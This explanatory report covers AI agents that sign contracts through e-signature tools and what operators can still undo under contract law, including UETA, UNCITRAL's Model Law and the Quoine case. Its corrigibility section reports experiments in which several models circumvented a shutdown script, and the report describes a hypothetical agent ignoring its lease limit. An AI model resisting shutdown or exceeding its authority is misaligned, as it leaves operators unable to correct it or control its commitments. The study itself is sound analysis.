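# AI agents that sign binding contracts and what their operators can still undo

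## Why correcting an agent does not cancel its contracts

An AI *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, such as e-mail, payment or signature services, without a person reviewing each step. Companies use agents to order stock, buy currency and send out agreements. Since April 2026, an agent has managed a shop in San Francisco, where it decided to fire an employee, as Barmann reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026). The *operator* is the person or company that uses the agent and in whose name it acts. The *counterparty* is the other party to a contract the agent makes. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, one difference between agents and AI that only produces content is that agents can bind a user to a deal.

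*Correction* here means any change by which the operator stops, repairs, retrains or replaces the agent. A *commitment* is a promise made through the agent that the counterparty can enforce or will give up only for payment. Correction happens on the operator's side, but a commitment involves a second party, so it survives the agent's correction much as a lease survives the resignation of the manager who signed it. *Unwinding* means ending or neutralising existing commitments, which is a separate job from stopping new ones.

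In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another, and an AI system does not acquire that status just because engineers call it an agent. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the engineers' kind by four components: a goal, a generator that works out courses of action while the system runs, a memory, and an interface to the outside world. Foster leaves authority off the list because it is a relation between the agent and the party it acts for. An agent may therefore be able to spend money on something it has no permission to buy. A counterparty who receives a signed document usually cannot tell whether the agent had permission to sign it.

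### Where the operator loses the power to undo a signature

Suppose an operator asks its agent to find and rent extra space, and gives it access to an electronic-signature service and the company's signature. Products that connect agents to such services are now ordinary. Docusign, which runs one of these services, set September 30, 2026 as the date for opening it to every AI agent. In *The Agreement Layer for the Modern Agentic Enterprise*, Docusign's product chief, Sheldon, lists sending and tracking agreements among the uses.

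When the agent decides to take the lease, the model outputs a structured request and other code carries it out, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. Until that code runs, the operator's software can discard the request at no cost. An operator who wants time to review the decision can add a *hold window*, a set delay between the agent's decision and its legal or technical effect, during which someone can cancel.

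The next check, and the last before anything is sent, comes at the tool call, when the surrounding software passes the request to the signature service. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but an operator can leave the human out. Toolmakers can also label their tools with four yes-or-no hints, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project introduced as a basic vocabulary of risk. Three of them help the software decide whether to ask for confirmation, and one of those three separates destructive changes from additive ones. Signing a lease is additive on a literal reading, so software that stopped only for destructive calls would let it proceed without confirmation.

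Once the call runs, the service e-mails the document to the landlord, but the operator can still withdraw it. Docusign calls the package of documents and recipients an envelope. According to Gazit, in *Common API Tasks*, the sender can void an envelope while it is in process, but not after it is complete. When the sender voids an envelope, the service e-mails every recipient to report the cancellation. The law is roughly similar. A party can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, although a promise to keep the offer open for a fixed time may be binding.

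Once the landlord signs, the operator can no longer undo the lease alone. The signing envelope is complete, so the void command no longer works. The parties have also exchanged offer and acceptance, which forms a contract whether people or machines send the messages. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, wrote the Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national statutes. Under Article 5, a contract does not lose its validity solely because no natural person reviewed the steps that formed it. The American E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the law can attribute the electronic agent's action to the person it would bind, a condition Baker McKenzie stresses. *Attribution* means legally treating an automated system's action as a person's action.

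To get out of the lease, the operator now needs the landlord's consent, a right to leave under the lease, or a legal ground for setting it aside. Without one of these, the operator has to pay. A repaired agent can help end the lease, since UNCITRAL's template covers automated termination as well as automated signing, but only in ways that the contract, the law or the landlord allows.

How long an operator has to stop a contract depends largely on who signs first. In the lease above, the agent signs first, so the operator can change its mind in the hours or days before the landlord replies. If the landlord has already signed, or a bank has quoted a firm price and is waiting for an answer, the agent's own message is the acceptance, and the operator can stop it only before the tool call runs. Voiding the envelope therefore protects the operator only when the agent signs first.

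The parties can also agree on a period during which a contract can still be cancelled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends writing such periods into the contract or the platform's terms for high-value commitments, and requiring the operator to approve any irreversible transaction beforehand. It cautions that cancellation periods work "only at human speed". If an agent signs forty agreements in an afternoon, the period may end before anyone has read them all.

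### Corrigibility, and what it leaves out

AI safety researchers call the property of not resisting correction *corrigibility*. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four conditions. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems.

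They thought this worth a paper because an agent that maximises almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it will achieve more of that goal by continuing to run. Researchers dispute how far this describes real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three 2025 models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Thorstad thinks the results give little support to the larger fears about AI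 catastrophe but are a good reason to give clear shutdown instructions.

The dispute matters less for a purchasing agent than one might expect. If the agent can act only by sending requests to other code, the operator can cut off that code or cancel the agent's passwords, whatever the model outputs. This section therefore assumes the best case, an agent that meets all four conditions and stops the moment anyone asks.

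A corrigible agent can still leave its operator with a 36-month lease. The four conditions for corrigibility cover the system, its safety measures, its subsystems and its dealings with its programmers, but none of them mentions the other party to a contract. In the simplified model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent takes an action, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then takes a second action. The agent signs the lease in the first step, and even perfect obedience to the button affects only what it does in the third.

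One design they analyse shows how an agent could be indifferent to its own shutdown and careless about commitments for the same reason. Let N be the agent's ordinary goal, S a goal that rewards shutting down, and *a* the agent's first action. The agent maximises U, where

U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(*a*), if somebody does

f(*a*) = E[N | not pressed, *a*] − E[S | pressed, *a*]

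E stands for an expected value. The correction term f replaces the value the agent expects from S with the value it would have expected from N if nobody had pressed the button. Both branches then have the same expected value, E[N | not pressed, *a*], so the agent, as intended, will not give up any of that value to make a press more or less likely. But it also chooses its first action as if nobody would ever press the button.

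Soares and colleagues count this as a serious defect, because such an agent would give up nothing, however small, to make the machinery it builds obey a shutdown command. (They also find other faults in the design and conclude that the problem is unsolved.) The same reasoning applies to contracts. Suppose the agent is offered two leases that are identical except that the second costs a dollar a month more and lets the operator leave if it has had to shut the agent down. The agent takes the first, because it gives no weight to the possibility of being shut down, which is the only case in which the right to leave would be useful.

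The 2015 paper comes close to the contract problem near its end, where it discusses what "shut down" should mean for an agent that has started to construct a building. Halting the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the structure down would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. The paper leaves the question open. A signed lease is worse than a half-finished building in at least one way, because an owner can demolish its own building, but the landlord holds a claim to rent against the operator. Halting, repairing or completely replacing the agent does not affect that claim.

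Some later definitions are stricter. *Human Control* (2023) defines a variant called shutdown instructability and shows that it implies both proper shutdown and avoidance of harm to the user. Applied to contracts, that guarantee would have to limit what the agent signs before anyone orders it to stop, because the rent is still due after the agent obediently shuts down. Foster reaches a similar conclusion from computer engineering. Operating systems enforce limits by killing a program that exceeds them, but by then an agent may already have taken irreversible actions.

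### A retailer with three contracts

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to forecast sales and arrange whatever the forecast requires. A fault makes the agent overstate future demand. The *detection lag*, which is the time from the start of a fault to its discovery, is 20 days. During that time, the agent signs three contracts.

| Contract | Length | Terms | Payments promised |
|---|---|---|---|
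| Lease | 36 months | $8,000 a month | $288,000 |
| Currency forward | 12 months | buy €1,000,000 at $1.10 per euro | $1,100,000, in return for the euros |
| Supply order | 12 months | 1,000 units a month at $20 each | $240,000 |

The lease lets the retailer use premises for a fixed term in exchange for rent. A forward contract fixes today the price of a later exchange. Under this one, the retailer must pay $1,100,000 for €1,000,000 in 12 months, whatever a euro costs by then. The supply order is take-or-pay, which means the retailer owes $20,000 each month whether or not it takes the goods.

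The retailer has paid no rent, no euros have changed hands, and the supplier has shipped nothing. The retailer can call off all three contracts if the counterparties agree, but they have no duty to agree just because performance has not begun. The promises took effect when the parties exchanged them, and the other side may have acted on them since. The landlord may have turned away another tenant, the bank may have made an opposite trade to cover itself, and the supplier may have reserved its production line. If a retailer could escape its contracts by announcing that it had repaired its software, nobody would accept an agent's signature.

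So on day 20 the retailer can have an accurate forecast by the afternoon and still owe everything in the table. It next needs to know how long it is bound by each contract. The *binding period* runs from signature to the first date on which the operator can leave without the counterparty's consent. For the lease, that is the full 36 months unless it contains a *break clause*, a term that lets a party leave early on stated notice.

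Leaving a commitment also has an *exit cost*, which is what the operator loses by leaving at a given date, after any resale, re-letting or offsetting trade. It can be far smaller than the sum promised, because somebody else may want the premises or the goods. Reselling the unwanted units would be a *compensating action*, a later step that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. The retailer would recover some money, but the supply order would still stand.

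An operator can also limit exit costs before anything goes wrong by setting an *exit-cost budget*, a ceiling on the total exit cost of the commitments an agent may have open at one time. The retailer's three contracts would not have triggered an ordinary spending cap, because on day 20 the agent had not yet spent any money on them.

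## Checking whether the operator is bound

An operator should check whether a contract binds it before paying a landlord, bank or supplier to release it. An operator that deployed the agent itself is usually bound. The exceptions depend on who controlled the agent, what the counterparty knew about the agent's limits, and what form the law requires for that type of contract, all of which the operator can look up.

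### Can a contract form if nobody reviewed it?

In the United States, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) prevents a contract from being challenged solely because a machine made it. The contract can still be challenged for fraud, mistake or on any other ground. The Act's condition that the machine's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound" matters more, because the Act does not define it. Baker McKenzie reads this as leaving judges room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

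Every state except New York has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under its section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats that rule word for word. A companion rule covers an electronic agent dealing with a person, so it doesn't matter whether the retailer's landlord read the lease or left it to software. UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can show that agreement, as it does when a landlord signs through an electronic-signature service.

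UETA's drafters wrote that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine, which answers the objection that nobody at the retailer intended this lease. That position was easier to defend in 1999, when a program followed steps someone had laid down, than it is for a model that picks premises nobody had mentioned. Even so, Zhai (2026) concludes in *Autonomous systems* that existing contract law can accommodate systems that make contractual decisions independently, without a special regime.

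Article 5 of UNCITRAL's Model Law leads to the same result and also protects individual steps, such as an offer or a notice. The Model Law is not limited to particular types of contract, so it can apply to a lease as well as a sale, but mandatory rules in other laws override it.

### Whose act was it?

UETA's section 9 fills part of the gap that E-SIGN leaves. It attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and anyone may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. In one of the drafters' examples, a computer is programmed to issue a purchase order in its owner's name when it receives certain stock data. The retailer's supply order is almost identical to this example. The lease is less similar because the agent chose the premises and the terms itself.

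Article 7 of the Model Law gives a fuller test. The parties can agree on their own procedure for attribution, which is a matter for the contract's drafting. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. It lists five factors that may be relevant:

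- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- the customs of the trade and the parties' past practice

The lease is the retailer's act because the retailer deployed the agent, set its task and stood to gain the premises. That holds even though no manager knew what the agent was doing, because the test requires neither awareness of each operation nor any finding about the user's state of mind. It also holds even though another company built the agent and runs it as a service. UNCITRAL wrote article 7 with such systems in mind, and the article leaves the retailer free to bring a separate claim against the supplier.

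It is harder to tell whether a company is bound when an employee connects an agent to its signature account without asking anyone, because the person "using" the agent might then be the employee. Article 7 does not displace the ordinary law on acting for others, so a court would then ask whether the employee had power to bind the company. If a thief has stolen the account's password, the thief is the user, and the company will need access records to prove it.

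Under article 7 of the Model Law, the retailer can't avoid attribution just because it never expected its agent to take a three-year lease. It has to base that argument on the law of mistake or on the Model Law's optional article 8, which in some circumstances stops a counterparty from relying on an action it should have known was unexpected.

The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, though the United Nations General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024. UNCITRAL publishes a table of the countries that have adopted its model laws, and an operator should check the entry for the country whose law governs the contract. If that country has not enacted the new law, the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce may apply instead. More than 90 states had enacted the 1996 text by the time UNCITRAL adopted the new one. Under the 1996 text, a message counts as the sender's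 if it came from an automatic system that the sender programmed or had someone program. That wording fits a stock system the operator built in-house better than an agent it rents.

### Do the operator's private limits count?

Suppose the retailer had instructed its agent never to sign a lease longer than 12 months, and the fault made the agent ignore the instruction. If a human employee had done this, a court would distinguish two kinds of authority. *Actual authority* covers what the employer told the employee to do and what the employee reasonably understood the instructions to include. *Apparent authority* arises when the employer's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the employee may act. An employee who breaks a private limit lacks actual authority but can still bind the employer through apparent authority, because the outsider never saw the limit.

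*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains why the law protects the other party to a contract an agent signs. If employers could keep the profitable contracts and disown the imprudent ones, nobody could safely deal with an employee. The case for protection is at least as strong when software signs. A human agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable on the deal. An AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm FKKS points out in *Agentic AI Part II*, so the other party has nobody to sue if the operator is not bound.

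Apparent authority may not matter here, because the retailer's actual instructions were loose. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant whose employer wants an urgent document in a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant likely has authority to do so, because the employer stated the goal and left the method open. The retailer similarly told its agent to arrange whatever the forecast required. If it had told a human buyer the same thing, it would struggle to argue that the lease was unauthorised.

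Lawyers disagree about how much of this applies to software. Legal agency is a consensual relationship (DeMott and Tan, 2025, *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*), and software cannot consent. Deborah DeMott, the sole reporter for the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, addresses this problem in a 2026 article reviewed by Mik (2026) in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. DeMott considers an AI agent an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and the legal agent of neither. She still sees a use for apparent authority, which could make an operator liable when it presents the tool to others as able to deal on the operator's behalf. Outsiders cannot see the tool's instructions or tell whether it is working properly.

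Mik replies that the doctrine may be redundant. If the agent is a tool, its user is liable for what it does without any theory of authority. Mik also doubts that the doctrine fits the facts. It assumes that the outsider sees one party acting for another, but a shopper on Amazon's website may not distinguish Amazon from its bot. The doctrine fits even less well when two AI agents deal with each other.

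Both approaches give the retailer the same result if the landlord did not know about the 12-month limit. If the landlord did know, apparent authority fails, because the landlord could not reasonably have believed that the agent had power to sign for 36 months. On Mik's approach, the retailer would need a defence from another part of contract law, such as the rules on mistake. Under either approach, an operator that wants to rely on its limits should tell counterparties about them in advance and in writing, as companies do when they give a bank a list of the employees who may trade currency.

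Desai and Riedl would build much of this into software. They treat agency law as a list of harms to design against, since the threat of a lawsuit does not deter a program as it might an employee. The law relies on human agents to disclose whom they act for, and some don't, but the interfaces between programs can reject requests that lack the required information. A seller's interface could, for instance, refuse any order without the buyer's identity and spending limit. Their approach is more convincing for shopping than for leases. In one of their examples, an agent buys a $399 record player for a customer who can also set up bank alerts and dispute the charge afterwards. A landlord who receives a lease by e-mail has no interface to screen it, and no card company can reverse the signature.

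DeMott identifies another drawback of treating software as a legal agent. The law treats a principal as knowing the material facts its agent knows, so the retailer might count as knowing about a defect in the premises because the agent had processed a survey that no employee opened. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify litigation. Mik is warier, because the doctrine assumes knowledge in a human brain, and nobody can easily extract what a neural network "knows".

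An operator's later conduct can also undermine a good argument that it isn't bound. If the retailer discovers an unauthorised lease and moves in anyway, a court may well conclude that the retailer has approved the lease.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and other cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including what its chatbot said. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling if he applied within 90 days. He applied in time, but Air Canada refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, but the tribunal rejected this.

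*Moffatt* supports the idea that a company is responsible for its software, but it is not authority for enforcing a contract that an agent signed. The claimant won on negligent misrepresentation, which compensates someone who relied on carelessly false information. The chatbot had described a policy and had not signed a contract. The case was also decided by a small claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind courts.

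An older American case is closer to the retailer's position. In 1972 a federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a car policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. The court treated the computer's error as the company's own, though the computer was nothing like a modern agent.

Baker McKenzie reported in mid-2026 that few American court decisions mention AI agents. It describes an early test case about access to a website, in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent. A district court rejected the argument that the agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter the site, but the court's order is on hold during an appeal. California has passed a statute that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though it leaves other defences intact.

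Hinojosa recounts a social-media post about a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount on an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the dispute never reached a judge. Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should protect people who rely on an official chatbot. But this customer had reportedly spent an hour talking the bot into the discount, so it is hard to call any belief in the bot's authority reasonable.

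### Does the contract need a special form?

A contract that is clearly the operator's act can still fail if it lacks the form the law requires. For goods worth $500 or more, American law generally requires a signed record that states the quantity. The supply order should meet this requirement, since it specifies 1,000 units a month. Leases are subject to more rules. E-SIGN and UETA let an electronic record count as a writing and an electronic signature count as a signature, but they leave other requirements in place.

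| Lease longer than | Common rule | The retailer's 36-month lease |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Most US states require a signed document | Needs one, and an electronic lease can serve |
| Three years | England and Wales require a deed | Needs no deed if it starts at once, at a market rent and without an upfront premium |
| Seven years | England and Wales require registration | Needs no registration unless it starts more than three months after the grant |

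New York adds a condition to the one-year rule. If someone else signs for the tenant, the tenant must have authorised that person in writing. A case could therefore depend on whether the court treats the software as a tool or as something closer to an agent. If it is a tool, the signature is the retailer's own and no written authority is necessary. Otherwise, the landlord may have to produce a document that authorises the software to sign. An operator that wants its agent's leases to hold should write that document anyway.

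In England and Wales, the retailer's 36-month lease does not need a deed if it takes effect at once, because the exemption covers terms of up to three years. A lease signed today that begins next month needs a deed however short it is. A company usually executes a deed through two authorised signatories (directors or the company secretary) or through one director and a witness, and an AI agent cannot fill any of those roles.

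A failed deed may not free the retailer, though. English courts can treat a defective lease as an enforceable agreement to grant a proper one if both sides signed a document containing all the agreed terms. The agent's lease may well meet that test if the court accepts the agent's signature as the retailer's. Similarly, an unregistered ten-year lease does not create the full legal interest, but it can still operate as a contract between the landlord and the tenant. In Massachusetts, a lease of more than seven years binds the landlord and tenant who signed it even if it is not recorded. Recording the lease, or a notice of it, protects the tenant against people who later acquire the property without knowing of the lease.

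Some American states require more than a signature for longer leases. In Ohio, the landlord must acknowledge a lease of more than three years before a notary or similar official. E-SIGN lets the notary sign electronically but does not remove the requirement for one. The retailer's lease is short enough to avoid this rule too. A court may enforce a lease against a retailer that has moved in and paid rent even if a required document is missing, so the retailer should check the lease's form before moving in.

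## Checking whether a mistaken contract can be set aside

A contract that is the operator's own act and in the right legal form can still be set aside because somebody made a mistake, but courts rarely allow it. The retailer's case is especially weak because its agent overestimated demand and then signed three contracts at ordinary prices. An operator has a better chance when the other side could see the error, such as an extra zero on the rent.

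Lawyers call a mistake *unilateral* when only one side makes it. The retailer's mistake is unilateral, because the landlord, the bank and the supplier all meant what they signed. If one of them had lied to the agent, or hidden text in a document to steer it, the retailer could also allege fraud or misrepresentation, but none of them did.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The leading decision on unilateral mistake in contracts made between machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped posting offers, and nobody was warned because the alert for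 that failure was off.

Over the next six days, the list of open offers shrank. On April 19, the exchange's software used the few that remained to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had also run short of data. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for that situation, far above the market rate of about 0.04.

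The programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. One of the two customers had about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange sold about 3,000 on its behalf. Quoine noticed the trades the next day, cancelled them and reversed the transfers, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible, and the court held that this applied to the exchange as well as its users. Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website that reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice for the statement to become part of the contract. The court also refused to imply a right to reverse trades, since that would contradict the express term. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades, unless they were invalid for mistake.

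The retailer could face the same problem on day 20. If it stops paying rent because it believes the lease is invalid, and a court later disagrees, the retailer is the party in breach.

### Was there a mistake about the terms?

Singapore law gives a mistaken party two ways to escape a contract. At common law, a contract is *void*, meaning that it never existed, if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, can make a contract *voidable*, meaning valid until someone has it set aside, if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The mistaken party's carelessness can count against it in equity, so a retailer that took 20 days to notice its fault could have a weaker case.

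The four judges in the majority found no mistake about a term, because both programs had traded at the prices their code produced. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and at common law a mistake about the circumstances of a contract does not undo it. The majority relied on a 2008 English case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, in which a company settled a claim after an employee used the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The settlement stood even though the other side had noticed the error and kept quiet.

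This is a serious problem for the retailer. Its agent offered $8,000 a month for 36 months, and the landlord accepted those terms. The error was in the sales forecast, which is not in the lease. On the reasoning in *Statoil*, the lease would stand even if the landlord had guessed that the retailer was expanding too fast. The same problem applies to the forward and the supply order. The retailer would have a stronger case if its agent had calculated a rent of $8,000 and sent an offer of $80,000.

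American courts start from a broader idea of mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law, the mistake can concern any basic assumption behind the contract. The contract can be set aside only if the mistake materially affects the exchange, the mistaken party does not bear the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

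That sounds more promising for the retailer, but a wrong prediction about the future does not count as a mistake under the Restatement. The retailer could reply that it was wrong about a present fact because it believed its software worked. A court might well answer that the retailer took that risk when it let the software sign contracts without review.

### Whose knowledge counts when machines trade?

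The Singapore Court of Appeal also considered what B2C2 knew, in case there had been a relevant mistake. No person was watching when the programs traded, so the majority looked to the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

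Knowledge gained after the programming also counts, up to the moment of the contract. A firm that discovers a counterparty's fault and keeps its program running to profit from that fault cannot rely on the code having been written innocently. But Boonen learned of the breakdown only after the trades. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm in strange market conditions, and that he had already lowered it twice. Quoine's defence of mistake therefore failed.

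The majority's underlying reason was that the parties had chosen to trade by machine and had not bargained for a right to review the results. The majority would not give them one afterwards. In *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, an extended critique of the decision, Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) also treat the choice to rely on technology as central to the case.

Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen of B2C2 had e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the lack of human involvement overnight was no reason to let B2C2 keep a windfall that it recognised as an error at first sight. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought.

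Mance agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, so he would have granted relief in equity. He preferred equity partly because a court applying it can refuse to undo a trade if an innocent third party has since bought the asset. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this should prevent relief.

The majority's rule gives traders certainty, but it makes mistake very hard to prove against a programmer who had any legitimate reason for choosing a price. Mance's test is closer to the way courts treat deals between people, but it needs a limit on what the imagined trader knows. Anyone who knows the market can see that 10 bitcoin for one ether is an error, but a landlord who knows the market would see nothing wrong with the retailer's lease unless they also knew about the faulty forecast. Mance wrote of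 "market circumstances", so the retailer probably couldn't set the lease aside even under his test.

### When no programmer chose the terms

Both programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The majority could therefore trace a price back to the person who had typed it in. An agent built on a trained model may offer a rent that nobody typed in or foresaw.

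This matters less if a person signs for the other side. The retailer is the mistaken party, so the court needs to know what the landlord knew. If the landlord read the lease before signing, the court can ask them.

The problem arises when the landlord uses an agent too. The company that trained the landlord's model does not know about the premises, and the landlord's staff may not have seen the offer. If only human knowledge counts, nobody knew of the mistake, and a landlord could avoid the law of mistake by having an agent sign. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik made a similar objection to the trial judgment in *Quoine*. The appeal judges replied that a programmer need not foresee the particular mistake, as long as he designed the program to exploit mistakes of that type. A court may find no such design choice to examine in a trained model.

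*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes the difficulty a court may have in finding out what an AI system "knew" as a black box problem. During training, a system can adjust the weight it gives to each input, even when people have labelled the data, and this obscures its logic. If nobody can work out that logic, the law needs another way to decide what the party using the system knew.

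The majority's wording covers the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, so a court could read the instructions the landlord gave its agent and ask what the landlord's staff learned before the agent signed. The drafters of UNCITRAL's Model Law considered a similar rule for determining a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation. They left it out because legal requirements vary so much, and they trusted judges to identify what matters in each case.

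Mance's test fits learning systems better, because a court can apply it without examining how the machine works. But it comes from a dissent, and the majority limited its own rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". An operator whose agent deals with other agents should therefore treat the question as open, even in Singapore.

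### Article 8 and the absurd price

The Model Law's optional article 8 starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does, and then makes an exception. The counterparty cannot rely on the system's action if, in all the circumstances, both of these conditions hold:

- the operator could not reasonably have expected the action
- the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the operator did not expect it

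The exception covers unexpected results from systems that work as designed, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and outside interference. Where it applies, the operator can deny that a contract exists or that it includes an unexpected term.

The retailer may fail the first condition. A court would judge objectively what the retailer expected when the agent acted, considering factors such as the type of transaction and the customs of the trade. The retailer told its agent to arrange whatever the forecast required, and forecasts are sometimes wrong. According to UNCITRAL, information about how the system works may also be relevant, though it might not be decisive if the operator could not readily understand it. A plain warning in the manual that the agent sometimes ignores its limits would weaken the retailer's case.

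The second condition is even harder for the retailer to meet, because nothing in the three contracts looks wrong to the counterparties. The table compares each contract, assuming the agent agreed to market prices, with a version that a sensible counterparty should question.

| Contract | What the agent signed | What might qualify under article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | $8,000 a month, the market rent | $80,000 a month for the same premises |
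| Currency forward | $1.10 per euro, the market rate | $11 per euro |
| Supply order | 1,000 units a month, from a new customer | 1,000 units a month, from a customer that has never taken more than 50 |

The second condition can be met without an absurd price, as in the supply order. A supplier that has dealt with the retailer for years may have reason to query a sudden jump in volume, but a new supplier has no past orders to compare it with. Telling the landlord in advance about the agent's 12-month limit would also have met the condition, even at an ordinary rent.

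Article 8 is more generous to the operator than the majority's approach in *Quoine*, because the operator does not have to show that its mistake concerned a term or that the counterparty behaved unconscionably. Quoine's customers might still have lost under Article 8, though. UNCITRAL's guide specifies when to judge the operator's expectations but not when to judge the counterparty's knowledge, and a court might look only at the moment of the trades, when nobody at B2C2 was watching.

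An operator also has to check whether article 8 applies. A country can leave it out when enacting the rest of the Model Law, because some of those who worked on the Model Law thought a separate rule unnecessary, and even undesirable if it interfered with a country's existing law of mistake. The parties can also agree to exclude it, so the operator should check the counterparty's standard terms for an exclusion. Article 8 does not replace other remedies for mistake or an exchange's own rules for cancelling erroneous trades.

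### Input errors by people

Two other rules let people undo errors in electronic contracts, but they mostly protect those who deal with the operator's agent. Under Section 10 of the American UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the result if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, the individual must notify the other side promptly on learning of the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying anything received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this protection.

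Article 14 of the United Nations Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 gives a person who makes an input error, or the company that person was acting for, a similar right to withdraw the mistaken part of a message. The Convention can cover contracts between parties in different countries, but it excludes consumer purchases and foreign exchange transactions. The currency forward would therefore be excluded even if a human employee had mistyped the amount.

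If a supplier's employee quotes $2 a unit instead of $20 in a form run by the retailer's agent, and the form offers no chance to correct the figure, the supplier may be able to withdraw under UETA. The retailer has no matching right when its own agent gets a number wrong, because an agent is not an individual. The rule also doesn't help if a manager mistypes an instruction to the retailer's own agent, because it covers only dealings with another person's agent. The retailer can avoid most disputes over errors like the supplier's by having its agent show people a summary and ask them to confirm it.

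Section 10 has another rule that businesses can use when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting transmission errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes attaching a verifiable chain of authority to an agent's dealings and likens this to an agreed security procedure. Such a record could show the landlord that the agent had no authority to sign a 36-month lease. It would not reveal a bad forecast, and the lease would not count as a transmission error under section 10, because the landlord received exactly what the agent sent.

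### Consumers can change their minds, but businesses usually cannot

Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery. The period can last up to 12 months longer if the trader doesn't tell the consumer about the right. Exceptions include custom-made goods, goods whose price follows the financial markets, and hotel bookings for specific dates. Since June 2026, traders that sell through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function.

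The United States has no general federal equivalent for online shopping. The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their homes or at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, but it does not cover purchases made entirely online.

Neither set of rules helps the retailer, which is buying for its business. European law defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession, so a company cannot qualify. A business that wants time to change its mind generally has to negotiate for it. If the retailer's agent also sells to European consumers and prices goods too low, a customer can return them, but the retailer normally has to honour the sale.

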